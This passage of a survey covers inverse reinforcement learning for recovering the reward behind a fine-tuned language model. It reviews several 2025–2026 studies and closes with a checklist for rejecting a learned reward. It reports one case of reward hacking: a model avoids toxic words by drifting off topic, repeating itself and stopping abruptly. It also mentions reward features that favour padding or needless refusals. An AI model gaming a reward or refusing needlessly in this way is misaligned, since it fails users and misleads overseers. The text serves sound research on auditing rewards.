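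In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards, updating it over five rounds as they added data. They treated the fine-tuned model as a noisy expert rather than a perfect one. When they trained a new model to maximise the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds cut toxicity about as much as the original reward had, without these faults. In a separate comparison, learning the reward in one round was about as accurate as learning it in several, but left a far wider range of possible rewards. Checking accuracy alone can therefore miss faults that show up when a model is trained on the reward.

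The same study treats a narrowing distribution as evidence that the reward is becoming clearer, which is true only under the assumed model. An observer of the mistaken courier would grow steadily more certain of the wrong value. Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty rises almost in step with an input's distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989). Some of that is automatic in a linear model like theirs, because doubt about the feature weights affects an input's score more when its features lie further from the average.

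Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on the pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that the resulting rewards work better for retraining than those from standard IRL. This could backfire when the expert's skill is unknown, because a pair that a sensible reward ranks wrongly may be one where the expert made a mistake.

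Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *IR^3*. They made five experts by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each of five known reward models. They then recovered a reward for each expert by training a network to pick out the expert's answer from among answers by the original model. The rank correlation between recovered and true scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84 to 88% of pairs. New models trained on the recovered rewards were hard to tell from the experts, and GPT-4 judged the new model's answer better 46 to 49% of the time. But DPO, a method that trains on the pairs directly and produces no separate reward, came slightly closer to an even split (49.6%, against 48.1%). Reproducing the expert's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward is the right one.

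The method relies on a formula for the ideal result of fine-tuning. Training of this kind maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best possible model $\pi_E$ then satisfies

$$R(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt } x,$$

where $y$ is the answer. Training doesn't guarantee this optimum. Suppose one answer deserves 1 point more than another, $\lambda$ is 1, and the original model gives each of them even odds. An optimal model would prefer the better answer by 2.7 to 1. If training stops early and the odds reach only 1.5 to 1, the formula gives a difference of 0.4 points. An equal shortfall everywhere would merely rescale the reward. If the model had learned to be polite but had barely begun to learn arithmetic, IRL would conclude that its developers cared mostly about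 politeness.

The 12 to 16% of pairs on which the rewards disagree may reflect errors by the IRL method, incomplete training or both. Good recovery is encouraging evidence that the method copes with a fine-tuned network's errors, but those errors need not resemble a person's false beliefs or habits. Beigi and colleagues can also break the recovered reward into features and look for those that favour padding or needless refusals. This takes perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it works best for faults that somebody has already noticed.

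### When to reject a learned reward

The user should first decide what the reward is for and how large a loss is acceptable. The checks then run from cheap to expensive, and each has a result that should end the matter:

1. **Predict held-out behaviour, including at least one whole environment.** Reject the reward and its behavioural model if they predict no better than a simple rule, such as "the expert does what they did last time", or if they fail clearly in the held-out environment.
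2. **Recover known rewards from simulated experts.** Use as many demonstrations as the real expert gave. Reject the reward if the method can't recover a known one from an expert who fits its assumptions. Then simulate each mistake that the real expert might plausibly make, and reject the reward for any decision that one of these mistakes would reverse, unless other evidence rules the mistake out.
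3. **Bound the loss under every behavioural model still in play.** Don't act on the reward if the largest bound exceeds the acceptable loss.
4. **Optimise the reward in new environments, in simulation.** Reject it if the result is behaviour that the user had listed beforehand as a failure.
5. **Ask the expert and the people affected, and look at outcomes.** Reject the reward if it contradicts a clear answer about a trade-off, a repeated correction or a measured harm, unless there is a specific reason to distrust that evidence.

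After a rejection at the last step, the user should change the behavioural model before collecting more data of the same kind.
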